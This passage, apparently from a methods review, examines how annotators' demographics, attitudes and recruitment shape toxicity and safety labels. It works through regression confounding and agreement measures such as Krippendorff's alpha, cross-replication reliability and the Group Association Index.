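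The remedy is to publish exclusion rates by group and to run the analysis with and without the excluded people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) runs its analysis without exclusions, then drops respondents who gave the same answer to all 20 texts, then drops those with suspicious scores on an automated bot check. The main estimate that could be recalculated all three ways ranged only from −0.131 to −0.117. If a demographic gap appears under just one exclusion rule, researchers should report how many rules they tried.

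### Filtering noise within groups

Comparing annotators with others in their own group, instead of with everyone, protects a minority view that the whole group shares. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, turn this idea into a model. An earlier method called MACE assumes that each item has one true label. NUTMEG allows a separate true label $T_{ig}$ for each group $g$. If annotator $j$ belongs to group $g$, the probability of the label $y$ is

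$$P(Y_{ij}=y) = c_j\,\mathbf{1}[y=T_{ig}] + (1-c_j)\,\xi_j(y)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The annotator's competence $c_j$ is the probability of making a real attempt, which always yields the group's true label. Otherwise, the annotator "spams" by drawing a label from a personal distribution $\xi_j$. The GroupAnno model of Liu and colleagues also gives groups their own tendencies, but treats these as bias around a single true label shared by all groups.

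Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed and the amount of spam. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered the minority's labels much better when the groups often disagreed.

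High accuracy remained difficult to reach for small groups. When the groups disagreed on 20% of items and the spam rate was 10%, a minority of 45 people needed five labels per item for 92% accuracy. A minority of 15 would have needed more than 15 labels per item. Copying the majority's true labels would already be right for 80% of the items, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds.

When true disagreement was rare in the simulation, NUTMEG overestimated it, so finding separate labels for two demographic groups isn't evidence that the groups differ. The simulation also shares NUTMEG's central assumption that everyone in a group who tries will give the same label. In real data, NUTMEG would rate a careful annotator who is more lenient than the rest of the group as incompetent. It would therefore treat much of the lasting variation in strictness among POPQUORN's annotators as noise.

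On real POPQUORN labels, training a classifier on NUTMEG's output improved predictions of how each group rates politeness. For offensiveness, no method of combining labels did significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues interpret this to mean that the groups don't differ systematically in how they rate offensiveness. The result fits the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues, but it is weak evidence of no difference, partly because Ivey and colleagues first reduced the 1-to-5 ratings to two classes, counting 3 and above as offensive.

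### Cutting a scale into two classes

Such a cutoff discards any differences between ratings on the same side of it. In this made-up example, three groups rate the same comment from 1 to 5.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 2.1 | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Y | 20% | 50% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 2.3 | 80% | 30% | 15% |
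| Z | 35% | 20% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 2.1 | 65% | 45% | 0% |

Y is stricter than X, but only at the bottom of the scale, so a cut at 3 hides the difference. X and Z have the same average, but Z avoids the top of the scale, so Z looks 15 points stricter than X with a cut at 3 and 15 points more lenient with a cut at 4. A single severity term can't describe this pattern because it assumes everyone uses the steps of the scale in the same way.

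Sachdeva and colleagues discuss a real comment claiming that women don't need to be funny. Women rated it significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups largely agreed that it wasn't hate speech. Asking only the yes/no question about hate speech would have missed the difference.

Reducing ratings to yes/no labels also means more annotators are needed. If opinions about an item follow a bell curve, comparing two groups on yes/no labels split at the middle takes about 1.6 times as many people as comparing their ratings on a fine scale. If only the top 10% count as "toxic", it takes about 2.9 times as many.

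Merging categories can still be right when people don't use them in order. In a well-functioning scale, the thresholds $\tau_k$ rise from step to step. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Sachdeva and Boudol merged the answers on humiliation into three categories and those on violence and genocide into two, because this improved the fit to human ratings. The thresholds need checking even when agreement is high. Nine language models agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, although their thresholds were out of order.

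When a filter requires a yes/no label, its operator should set the cutoff according to their definition of "toxic" before anyone compares groups. When it doesn't, an ordinal model can use all the rating categories, and the gap between groups at each possible cutoff shows where on the scale they differ.

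## Separating demographics from attitudes, experience and recruitment

Even when large groups of Black and white annotators label the same items and understand the task in the same way, a gap between their labels could have several causes. Being Black in the United States may affect what people experience and believe, which may affect how toxic a comment seems to them. The researchers may also have happened to recruit younger Black annotators and older white ones, so that age explains part of the gap. The order of the questionnaire matters too, because annotators may answer questions about their own past differently right after reading twenty insults.

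Analysts usually respond by adding variables to a regression. Whether this helps depends on how each variable relates to race and to the labels.

| Type of variable | Example | What adjusting for it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | age, if a panel's white annotators are older | a part of the gap that isn't due to race |
| Mediator | having been a target of racist abuse | a part of the effect of race |
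| Consequence of the label | wanting the comment removed | most of any gap, whatever its cause |

### A race gap that disappears

Imagine 200 annotators who rate the same comments from 1 to 5 and say whether they consider racism a serious problem today.

| | Consider racism serious | Do not | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | 80 people, average 4.0 | 20 people, average 3.0 | 3.8 |
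| White annotators | 40 people, average 4.0 | 60 people, average 3.0 | 3.4 |

Black annotators give ratings 0.4 points higher on average, but the two groups give identical ratings among people with the same attitude. A regression that includes both race and attitude would therefore estimate a race coefficient of zero.

One reading is that race affects ratings through attitude. Black people experience racism more often, so more of them consider it serious, and people who consider it serious find the comments more toxic. Attitude is then a mediator, and the effect of race is 0.4 points. The zero measures only the difference in ratings between Black and white people who think alike about racism.

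Alternatively, recruitment may have created the gap. Perhaps 60% of both groups in the population consider racism serious, but the researchers recruited Black annotators through a civil rights organisation and white annotators on a website whose users care less about the subject. Race and attitude would then be correlated only in this sample, so attitude would be a confounder and the correct estimate of the gap between the groups in the population would be zero.

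The ratings are the same in both cases, so testing them can't show which reading is correct. A survey of the general population could help. If 70% of Black people and 50% of white people considered racism serious, reweighting the annotators to match would give averages of 3.7 and 3.5, which would mean that half of the gap came from recruitment.

To answer even the narrower question, the analyst has to adjust for attitude and for whatever influences both attitudes and labels. In the example, most Black annotators consider racism serious, but only a minority of white annotators do. Those white annotators may be younger or better educated than other white annotators, which could also affect their ratings. Comparing people with the same attitude would then compare typical Black annotators with unusual white ones.

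### Attitudes and ratings of anti-Black posts

Sap and colleagues measured attitudes in unusual detail. In their first study, 85% of participants were white and 13% Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. Everyone rated the offensiveness and racism of five anti-Black posts, five posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five posts with swearwords. The offensiveness score averages participants' ratings of how offensive a post seems "to you" and how offensive it could seem to anyone, so it partly reflects their guesses about other people's reactions.

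The participants then completed seven attitude scales. The table shows how each scale correlates with offensiveness ratings of the anti-Black posts, with conservative politics, and with being Black rather than white.

| Scale | What a high score means | Offensiveness | Conservative | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | denying racial inequality or resenting minorities | −0.51 | 0.70 | −0.19 |
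| Harm of hate speech | believing that offensive language harms minorities | 0.45 | −0.57 | not significant |
| Free offensive speech | opposing limits on offensive speech | −0.39 | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| Altruism | valuing equality and social justice | 0.38 | −0.52 | 0.16 |
| Empathy | sharing and imagining others' feelings | 0.29 | −0.12 | not significant |
| Traditionalism | valuing obedience, elders and customs | −0.21 | 0.53 | not significant |
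| Language purism | believing in correct English | −0.15 | 0.26 | not significant |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two variables have in common. By this measure, racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variance in these offensiveness ratings, and race for about 1%. Black participants still rated the posts as more offensive on average (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for white participants).

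Sap and colleagues tested each variable separately and don't report what happens to the race gap after adjusting for attitudes. The published correlations allow an estimate. If $r_{RY}$ is the correlation between race and ratings, $r_{AY}$ the correlation between attitude and ratings, and $r_{RA}$ the correlation between race and attitude, then the standardised coefficient for race after adjusting for attitude is

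$$\beta_R = \frac{r_{RY} - r_{AY}\,r_{RA}}{1 - r_{RA}^2}$$

The race gap of 0.30 standard deviations corresponds to an $r_{RY}$ of about 0.10. The product of the other two correlations, (−0.51) × (−0.19), is also about 0.10, so adjusting for racist beliefs reduces the gap to about 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.21. The same calculation reduces the gap between women and men only from 0.32 to 0.18.

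So the invented example closely resembles the real data, and both readings apply to the real data too. A Black participant's view of whether discrimination persists probably comes partly from experience, so the scale is a plausible mediator. But the participants were volunteers, so race and attitudes may be more or less strongly linked among them than in the population.

The scale may also overlap with the ratings it is supposed to explain. One of its statements is that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve, and one of the five posts is a white person's complaint about not getting government benefits for being white. Agreeing with the statement and finding the post harmless could be two expressions of the same opinion. Participants also completed the scales after reading the posts, so the posts may have influenced their answers.

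In their second study, Sap and colleagues used only the statement from each scale that had correlated best with toxicity ratings in the first study. That choice made a short questionnaire more predictive but probably increased this overlap. People who agreed with the racist-beliefs statement again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist.

### Opposite effects for different posts

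The same attitudes can make people stricter about one kind of post and more lenient about another. These correlations come from the first study.

| Annotator variable and rating | Anti-Black posts | African American English | Swearwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs, "racist" | −0.57 | 0.09 | not significant |
| Conservative politics, "racist" | −0.44 | 0.08 (nearly significant) | not significant |
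| Conservative politics, "offensive" | −0.37 | not significant | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism, "offensive" | −0.21 | not significant | 0.25 |

Sap and colleagues emphasise that people with racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic. The second association is weak, however. Racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variance in how racist the anti-Black posts seemed, but less than 1% for the posts in African American English. The contrast between anti-Black posts and swearwords is stronger. Conservatives were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearwords, so a general difference in strictness can't explain both.

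The second study gives better support for the result on African American English. Conservatives rated these posts as more offensive (coefficient 0.14) and more racist (0.21). For posts containing a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, the coefficient for racism was 0.47. But many of the posts in this study also contained vulgar words, so part of the effect may be a reaction to vulgarity.

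The result for race itself was less clear. Sap and colleagues expected white participants to find African American English more offensive than Black participants did, but the difference was only 0.14 standard deviations and not significant. With about 83 Black participants, the 95% interval extends to about 0.37, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate gap.

### Experience and the limits of one large regression

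Kumar and colleagues found that 29% of their participants said they had been a target of toxic content and 77% said they had seen it. Having been a target was associated with higher odds of labelling content toxic (odds ratio 1.483), while having seen such content was associated with lower odds (odds ratio 0.780). They suggest that targets may empathise with others who are attacked, while witnesses may become desensitised.

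The participants answered both questions after labelling, and the questions referred to comments "similar to" those they had just read, so the odds ratio of 0.780 has another possible explanation. Suppose half of the annotators are lenient and flag 20% of comments, and the other half are strict and flag 40%. The comments look like ordinary online talk to the lenient annotators, so 87% of them say they have seen similar ones. The strict annotators find the comments more shocking, and 67% of them say they have seen similar ones. Overall, 77% report having seen similar comments, as in the real sample, and the odds ratio is 0.77, even though past experience had no effect on anyone's labels. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling may have influenced the answers. Asking about experience before the labelling, and without referring to the comments, would have helped.

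Their regression contains many other variables, with odds ratios of 1.840 for people who consider religion very important, 1.330 for parents and 1.365 for people with an advanced degree. Ranking the odds ratios doesn't show that religion matters most, followed by LGBTQ+ identity (1.644) and having been a target (1.483), because they measure different kinds of effect. LGBTQ+ identity is a confounder for having been a target, so the 1.483 could at best estimate the whole effect of having been a target. The 1.644 leaves out whatever LGBTQ+ people's experience of being targeted contributes, because the regression also controls for that experience.

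The omitted part of the effect could be large. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which LGBTQ+ people were three times as likely as others to report several kinds of harassment. If that ratio held in their sample, about 67% of LGBTQ+ participants and 22% of the others would have been harassed. Taking the 1.483 at face value, adding this path back would raise the odds ratio from 1.64 to roughly 1.96. Other paths may lower the odds ratio. If LGBTQ+ people are less religious or less often parents because of how others treat them, adjusting for religion and parenthood removes those paths from the estimate.

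An analyst therefore needs a separate model for each question.

| Question | Adjust for | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Do LGBTQ+ people label differently? | differences that come from recruitment | experience of abuse, attitudes |
| Does being a target change how people label? | LGBTQ+ identity, age and other causes of both | attitudes that the abuse changed |
| Do LGBTQ+ people label differently from others with the same experience? | experience, and shared causes of experience and labels | consequences of the labels |

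Kumar and colleagues also asked what kinds of sites people use, including forums, but their regression doesn't include the answers. Maurer and colleagues included those answers in a later analysis of the same data and found that forum use changed how closely people's toxicity ratings followed their opinion on whether a comment should be removed. This doesn't show that forum users are stricter or more lenient overall.

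### How recruitment links attributes

In the DICES-350 counts from Prabhakaran and colleagues, 18 of 25 white annotators but only 5 of 23 Black annotators are in the oldest age band. If annotators in that band called conversations unsafe at a rate ten percentage points lower than younger annotators did, the white annotators' rate would be about five points lower than the Black annotators' rate, even if race made no difference. Race doesn't cause age, so it is right to adjust for age here.

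Adjusting for age also reduces precision only modestly. Comparing Black and white annotators within each age band and combining the results gives about as much information as two groups of 18, whereas the unadjusted comparison is equivalent to two groups of 24, so the standard error grows by about 16%. This assumes that the race gap is the same in every band, which is hard to check with so few people per band.

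Sometimes a simple bound is enough to judge whether a confounder explains a gap. Age could explain the whole 34-point race gap on the reply about the lynching tree only if older and younger annotators differed by about 68 points on that conversation. A 20-point difference by age would explain ten of the 34 points. Age could therefore account for part of the race gap, but probably not all of it.

Quotas can change the meaning of a gap even when they work as planned. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, each post received two labels from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black annotators, so half of the white annotators' labels came from conservatives. In the first study, conservatives rated anti-Black posts roughly 0.85 standard deviations lower than liberals did (converted from the published correlation). If politics mattered equally in the second study, reducing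 the conservative share of white labels from a half to a third would have raised the white average by about 0.14 standard deviations, nearly half the size of the race gap in the first study.

The first study also used quotas, and race and politics were not significantly correlated among its participants. In the United States as a whole, white people are more likely than Black people to call themselves conservative. The published race gap therefore leaves out most of the difference that comes from politics, and it might be larger in a representative sample.

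People also choose whether to take part. Sap and colleagues' advertisement for their screening survey encouraged "BIPOC people and conservatives" (BIPOC stands for Black, Indigenous and people of colour) to participate. Some versions of the survey's title stressed free speech and others stressed hate speech. Such invitations can link race to interest in the topic among participants. For example, suppose that 30% of every group care strongly about hate speech. If invited groups join regardless of interest, 30% of their participants care strongly. If people outside those groups are twice as likely to join when they care strongly, 46% of their participants do.

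Warnings can have a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues warned people that the comments might make them feel targeted or recall bad experiences, and anyone could decline. If the most sensitive members of frequently attacked groups declined, the remaining sample would understate how these groups differ from others. The warning was ethically necessary, so the remedy is to record, where possible, how many people from each group declined. They also required an approval rating of at least 95% from earlier jobs, which may have excluded people whose honest but unusual answers were rejected.

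Comparisons between countries combine even more differences. The comments in D3CODE are in English, so participants in Egypt or China had to read English well, which may set them apart from most people in those countries. Maurer and colleagues found that comment length was related to ratings differently among Egyptian participants than among others. This could reflect culture or the effect of reading long comments in a second language. A test of English comprehension would help separate the two.

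### Attitudes that nearly restate the label

Maurer and colleagues fitted three separate models to parts of the data from Kumar and colleagues. Only two annotator characteristics, neither of them demographic, had a clear effect of their own in all three models. These were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether the annotator thought it should be removed.

Annotators gave both answers about one particular comment, right after rating how toxic it was. A person who finds a comment extremely toxic will probably want it removed, so the wish to remove it hardly explains the rating and is closer to a second measure of the same opinion.

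Including such a variable can also hide a real demographic gap. Suppose comments seem more toxic to women than to men by an amount $g$, and both the toxicity rating and the answer about removal reflect how toxic the comment seems, plus some noise. If perceived toxicity accounts for a share $\lambda$ of the variance in the removal answers within each gender, then the gap after adjusting for those answers is

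$$g_{\text{adjusted}} = g\,(1-\lambda)$$

With a $\lambda$ of 0.8, a gap of 0.20 points shrinks to 0.04. Maurer and colleagues' models estimate what demographics add after controlling for whether the same person wants to see the same comment or have it removed, so they can't show that demographics are unimportant in these data.

Annotators' answers about toxicity and removal do contain some separate information. Kumar and colleagues report that 30% of participants would never remove a comment, including some who had rated at least one comment as extremely toxic. These participants may value free speech more than others do, so the answer about removal is useful for personalising a filter, one of the uses Maurer and colleagues have in mind. A simple test of whether a variable can help explain why groups differ is whether researchers could have measured it before the annotator read the item.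 They could have done so for general views on free speech, but not for an opinion about the item itself.

D3CODE measured its participants' attitudes with a questionnaire about moral values. Maurer and colleagues fitted two models to these data, and the only annotator characteristic with a clear effect of its own in both was the importance participants gave to protecting vulnerable people. Like racist beliefs in the study by Sap and colleagues, this value could mediate the effect of one demographic attribute and confound the effect of another.

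### Confounders in comparisons with language models

The same problem arises when researchers ask whose labels a language model matches. Alipour and colleagues used logistic regression across their five datasets to predict whether a language model (GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash) and an annotator would give a comment exactly the same label. With only the dataset, gender and ethnicity as predictors, the pseudo-$R^2$, a rough measure of how much a logistic model explains, was 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added what they call confounders.

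All of these added variables come from the labels. "Difficulty" is the spread of the labels for a comment. "Sensitivity" is the rank of the annotator's label among all the labels for that comment, and "agreement" is how close the label is to the average of the annotator's own demographic group. The regression also includes the label itself. If Black annotators find a comment more offensive because of their experience, that difference will appear in their labels and their sensitivity ranks. Adjusting for those variables would remove part of the effect of race.

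If a language model called every comment offensive, it would agree with an annotator exactly when the annotator also chose "offensive". The annotator's label would then fully explain agreement, and race would explain nothing more, even if one group called 30% of comments offensive and another 60%. The large increase in pseudo-$R^2$ is therefore weak evidence that confounders matter more than demographics.

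The race gap remained, however. The coefficient for Black annotators compared with white annotators went from −0.071 to −0.118, so their odds of matching a model were 7% lower before the adjustment and 11% lower after it. Alipour and colleagues conclude that the added variables don't fully account for the gap. That seems right, but the increase doesn't show that the adjustment revealed a hidden effect, because logistic coefficients tend to grow when a model gains strong predictors, and some of the predictors here are themselves consequences of how people label.

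A better adjustment would compare annotators on the same comment, which removes differences in difficulty without using the annotator's own label. Researchers could measure an annotator's strictness from their labels for other comments. Adjusting for strictness would still remove any effect of race on general strictness, so researchers should report the estimate with and without that adjustment.

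Attitudes cause similar difficulties. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with annotators' ratings of how racist anti-Black posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators with above-average racist beliefs and 0.17 for the rest, with a p-value of 0.056. They suggest that Perspective underestimates anti-Black content much as annotators with more racist beliefs do. But annotators with few racist beliefs may have rated nearly all of these posts as very racist, and so little variation in their ratings would tend to weaken the correlation.

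### When demographics matter anyway

If experience and attitudes account for most demographic gaps, researchers could ask about those instead of race or gender, though the answers may still reveal these attributes. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tried to predict the demographics of Kumar and colleagues' participants from their answers about their online habits, experiences and opinions. The predictions were correct 63% of the time for gender and 47% for race.

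The result for gender is modestly better than always guessing "woman", which would be right for about 52% of participants. The 47% accuracy for race is harder to judge. About 71% of participants are white and not Hispanic, so always guessing that category would be more accurate, unless the test sample was much more balanced. Jaggi and colleagues warn that harmless-looking questions can expose people's demographics, which is a reasonable concern even if the result for race is weaker than it looks.

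They also predicted toxicity ratings from the predicted demographics. For three of the four language and embedding models they tried, the error was about the same as with the participants' real demographics. They infer that demographics may add little to what the survey answers already contain. For the most accurate model, however, the average error on the scale from 0 to 4 was 0.66 points with predicted demographics and 0.61 with real ones. Even identical errors would be compatible with a large effect of race, because if race affects ratings through experience, it adds nothing to a prediction that already accounts for that experience.

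Demographic gaps can also matter whatever produces them. In the example with 200 annotators, suppose each group's attitudes are typical of its population. A filter trained only on the white annotators' labels would learn an average rating of 3.4, while Black users would give the same comments an average of 3.8. Adjusting for attitude would show that Black and white people with the same attitudes agree, but it would leave out the gap that affects the people who use the filter.

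There are also practical reasons to use demographics. A census provides the shares of age and racial groups in a population, so researchers can recruit or reweight annotators to match them. Comparable figures for beliefs about hate speech are rarer and depend on the wording of survey questions. People can also see whether a panel includes members of the groups a comment attacks, which may affect whether they consider the resulting rules legitimate.

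Demographic quotas are an imprecise way to obtain different views. Among Sap and colleagues' participants, race accounted for about 4% of the variance in racist beliefs and politics for about 49%. A panel could meet a racial quota and still consist almost entirely of liberals. Jaggi and colleagues warn of tokenism, the assumption that everyone in a demographic group holds the same opinion. Researchers who can afford it should therefore recruit by demographics and also measure attitudes before labelling starts. They can first report the demographic gap, adjusted only for accidental differences in recruitment, and then show how much of it remains among people with similar attitudes.

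## Measuring agreement within and across groups

The comparisons so far have been between group averages, but two groups can have the same average and still flag different comments. Some researchers therefore measure how well the members of a group agree with one another and with everyone else. Low agreement across a whole panel isn't, on its own, evidence of a demographic divide. In the invented example below, four annotators label six comments as toxic (1) or not toxic (0). The last two columns give two versions of the annotators' demographics.

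| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | woman | woman |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | woman | man |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | man | woman |
| S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | man | man |

In the first version, the women disagree with the men about comments 3 and 4, and each group is unanimous. In the second, Q and R have swapped genders, so each woman agrees completely with one of the men and disagrees with the other woman. The labels are the same in both versions, so any measure of overall agreement is also the same.

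The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Each comment in the example has six pairs of labels. Four of the six differ on comments 3 and 4, and none on the others, so $D_o$ is 8/36, or 0.22. For $D_e$, imagine drawing two of the 24 labels at random, whichever comments they belong to. Half of the labels are 1 and half are 0, so the two differ with probability $2 \times 12 \times 12 / (24 \times 23)$, or 0.52. Alpha is therefore 0.57. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce.

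On a popular scale from 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate". Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that fixed thresholds like these are too strict for subjective tasks, and cite values of only 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxicity. To learn anything about gender, the analyst has to calculate alpha separately for each group, which gives the group's inter-rater reliability (IRR). In the example, IRR is 1.00 for both women and men in the first version and 0.39 for both in the second.

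### Pairing annotators from different groups

A high IRR shows that a group's members agree with one another, but not whether outsiders agree with them. Wong and colleagues therefore introduced cross-replication reliability (xRR), which pairs each annotator from one group with each annotator from the other. If group $X$ gives each of $n$ items $R$ labels and group $Y$ gives each item $S$ labels, then

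$$\kappa_x(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}, \qquad d_o = \frac{1}{nRS}\sum_{i,r,s} D(x_{ri}, y_{si}), \qquad d_e = \frac{1}{n^2RS}\sum_{i,j,r,s} D(x_{ri}, y_{sj})$$

Here $x_{ri}$ is the label that annotator $r$ from group $X$ gave item $i$, and $y_{si}$ is the label that annotator $s$ from group $Y$ gave the same item. For categorical labels, $D$ is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ. For ratings, $D$ is the squared difference.

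In the first version of the example, a woman's and a man's labels on the same comment differ in 8 of the 24 pairs, so $d_o$ is 0.33. Both groups flag half of the comments, so $d_e$ is 0.50 and xRR is 0.33. In the second version, only 4 of the 24 pairs differ, so xRR rises to 0.67.

Alpha and xRR correct for chance slightly differently. Alpha pools everyone's labels, whereas xRR uses each group's own label rates, much as the older Cohen's kappa does for two annotators. Wong and colleagues consider xRR's approach safer when the groups may differ. They also give a version of xRR for data in which some items have more labels than others, which weights items by how many labels they have. An item that only one group labelled has no cross-group pairs, so the analyst should remove it first.

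### Correcting for noise

An xRR of 0.2 could mean that two groups have different views, or that individual annotators are inconsistent whichever group they belong to. Suppose each label combines the average view of the annotator's group with a personal remainder. A group's IRR is then roughly the share of the variance in its labels that comes from the shared view. If the two groups' views correlate at $\rho$ across items, xRR is about $\rho\sqrt{\mathrm{IRR}_X}\sqrt{\mathrm{IRR}_Y}$. Even two groups with identical views would have an xRR of only 0.2 if each had an IRR of 0.2. Dividing by the noise terms gives the normalised form:

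$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{IRR}_X}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{IRR}_Y}}$$

This is the correction for attenuation that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed for correlations in 1904. A value near 1 means that people from different groups agree about as much as is possible given the noise within each group.

Wong and colleagues tested the method on 3.9 million judgements of facial expressions in 38,499 videos. Annotators in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest used the same platform and template to mark which of 30 emotions they saw. At most two people in each city judged each video. The table shows some of the results, with normalised values in brackets.

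| Emotion | IRR, Mexico City | IRR, Kuala Lumpur | IRR, Budapest | xRR, Mexico City and Budapest | xRR, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.519 (0.91) | 0.604 (0.96) |
| Contentment | 0.449 | 0.636 | 0.228 | 0.272 (0.85) | −0.034 (−0.06) |
| Awe | 0.121 | 0.340 | 0.117 | 0.082 (0.69) | 0.043 (0.21) |
| Contemplation | 0.051 | 0.745 | 0.120 | 0.071 (0.90) | 0.036 (0.19) |
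| Shame | 0.019 | 0.438 | 0.126 | 0.106 (2.15) | 0.212 (2.31) |

For contentment, annotators in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed well within their own city but not at all with the other city. IRR alone would not have shown this difference. For awe, the low xRR between Mexico City and Budapest mostly reflects disagreement within each city, and the normalised xRR is much higher.

Across emotions and pairs of cities, the normalised values correlated 0.99 with Spearman's corrected correlations, which supports reading them the same way. But a correlation can't exceed 1, and the values for shame are above 2. The IRR in Mexico City is so close to zero that dividing by its square root inflates any error in xRR. The value for pride between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur is 1.41 for the same reason.

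Wong and colleagues give no confidence intervals but suggest a block bootstrap, which resamples whole blocks of data. The public data identify annotators only as "Rater 1" and "Rater 2", which don't refer to particular people, so nobody can resample individual annotators with all their labels from these files.

### The Group Association Index

Prabhakaran and colleagues combine the two kinds of agreement differently. Their Group Association Index (GAI) divides a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone outside it:

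$$\mathrm{GAI} = \frac{\mathrm{IRR}_{\text{group}}}{\mathrm{xRR}_{\text{group, others}}}$$

A GAI of 1 means no group association. Members agree more with one another than with outsiders when the GAI is above 1, and less when it is below 1. In the example with four annotators, both genders have a GAI of 3 in the first version and 0.58 in the second.

A group can have a GAI above 1 because its labels are less noisy, even if it doesn't have its own view. In DICES-350, the IRR is 0.187 for men and 0.160 for women, and the xRR between them is 0.175. This gives a GAI of 1.07 for men and 0.92 for women. But the normalised xRR is $0.175/\sqrt{0.187 \times 0.160}$, or 1.01, so these figures show no division between women and men, only that the men's labels are a little less noisy.

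When two groups make up the whole panel, the two measures are directly related:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{GAI}_X \times \mathrm{GAI}_Y}}$$

If one group's GAI is above 1 and the other's is below 1 by about the same factor, they cancel out. When two groups have different views but are about equally noisy, both GAIs should be above 1.

For smaller groups, the normalised form requires the IRR of everyone outside the group, which Prabhakaran and colleagues don't report. The last column below gives an estimate, made by treating agreement across the whole panel as an average over pairs of people and then removing the pairs that include a member of the group. The panel average is 0.173 whether calculated from the gender figures or the race figures.

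| Group | People | IRR | xRR | GAI | Normalised xRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | 1.16 |

White men and Latine women have similar GAIs for different reasons. Latine women agree unusually well both with one another and with everyone else, as expected if they label consistently and share the general view. White men agree well with one another, but their agreement with others is average. This is consistent with White men sharing a distinct view, though nine men are too few to be confident.

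Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that Asian and white women have low GAIs because these groups contain subgroups that agree more with outsiders. Noise could also explain most of the effect. If the nine Asian women shared the panel's general view but labelled less consistently, their xRR of 0.134 would imply an IRR of about 0.10, not far from the observed 0.073.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same measures for people who rated the safety of AI-generated images. Women had a GAI of 1.04, which the paper marks as significant before correction, but the normalised xRR between women and men is 0.99. White annotators had a GAI of 1.06 and Black annotators had one of 1.12. If the five ethnic groups were equally large, their normalised xRR values would be about 0.99 and 0.90, respectively. Only the result for Black annotators therefore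 suggests a different view of the images. Their GAI was high because their agreement with others was low (0.230, the lowest of the five groups), while their agreement with one another was ordinary (0.257).

Prabhakaran and colleagues also rank attributes by their highest GAI, which they call the diversity sensitivity index, to help decide which attributes to prioritise in recruitment. In DICES-350 it is 1.26 for combinations of race and gender, 1.14 for race, 1.07 for gender and 1.05 for age. But the index is the maximum over ten groups for the combinations, five for race, two for gender and three for age. The largest of ten noisy ratios tends to be higher than the largest of two, especially when the ten groups are smaller, so this ranking would favour finer divisions even if ratings did not differ systematically between groups.

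### Small denominators and few shared items

The most extreme GAI in GRASP comes from annotators over 50 in the region the paper calls the Sinosphere. In the data from 21 countries (D3), their IRR is 0.137 and their xRR is 0.061, for a GAI of 2.2. Raising xRR by 0.03 would lower the GAI to 1.5, and lowering xRR by the same amount would double the GAI to 4.4. The difference between IRR and xRR, 0.076, would change by only 0.03 in each case. For the Sinosphere as a whole, both measures are 0.087 and the GAI is 1.0, while its annotators aged 30 to 50 have a GAI of only 0.4.

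The ratio cannot be interpreted sensibly if xRR is zero or negative. The normalised form is unreliable when one of the IRRs is near zero, as the results for shame showed. Readers can spot both problems if IRR, xRR and their difference are each reported with an interval.

These values are uncertain partly because few members of the same group labelled the same items. D3's 4,554 items were split into roughly 130 batches of about 35, and about 33 people labelled each batch. If the 104 older annotators from the Sinosphere were spread across the batches at random within their region, only 30 to 40 of their 5,356 pairs would share any items.

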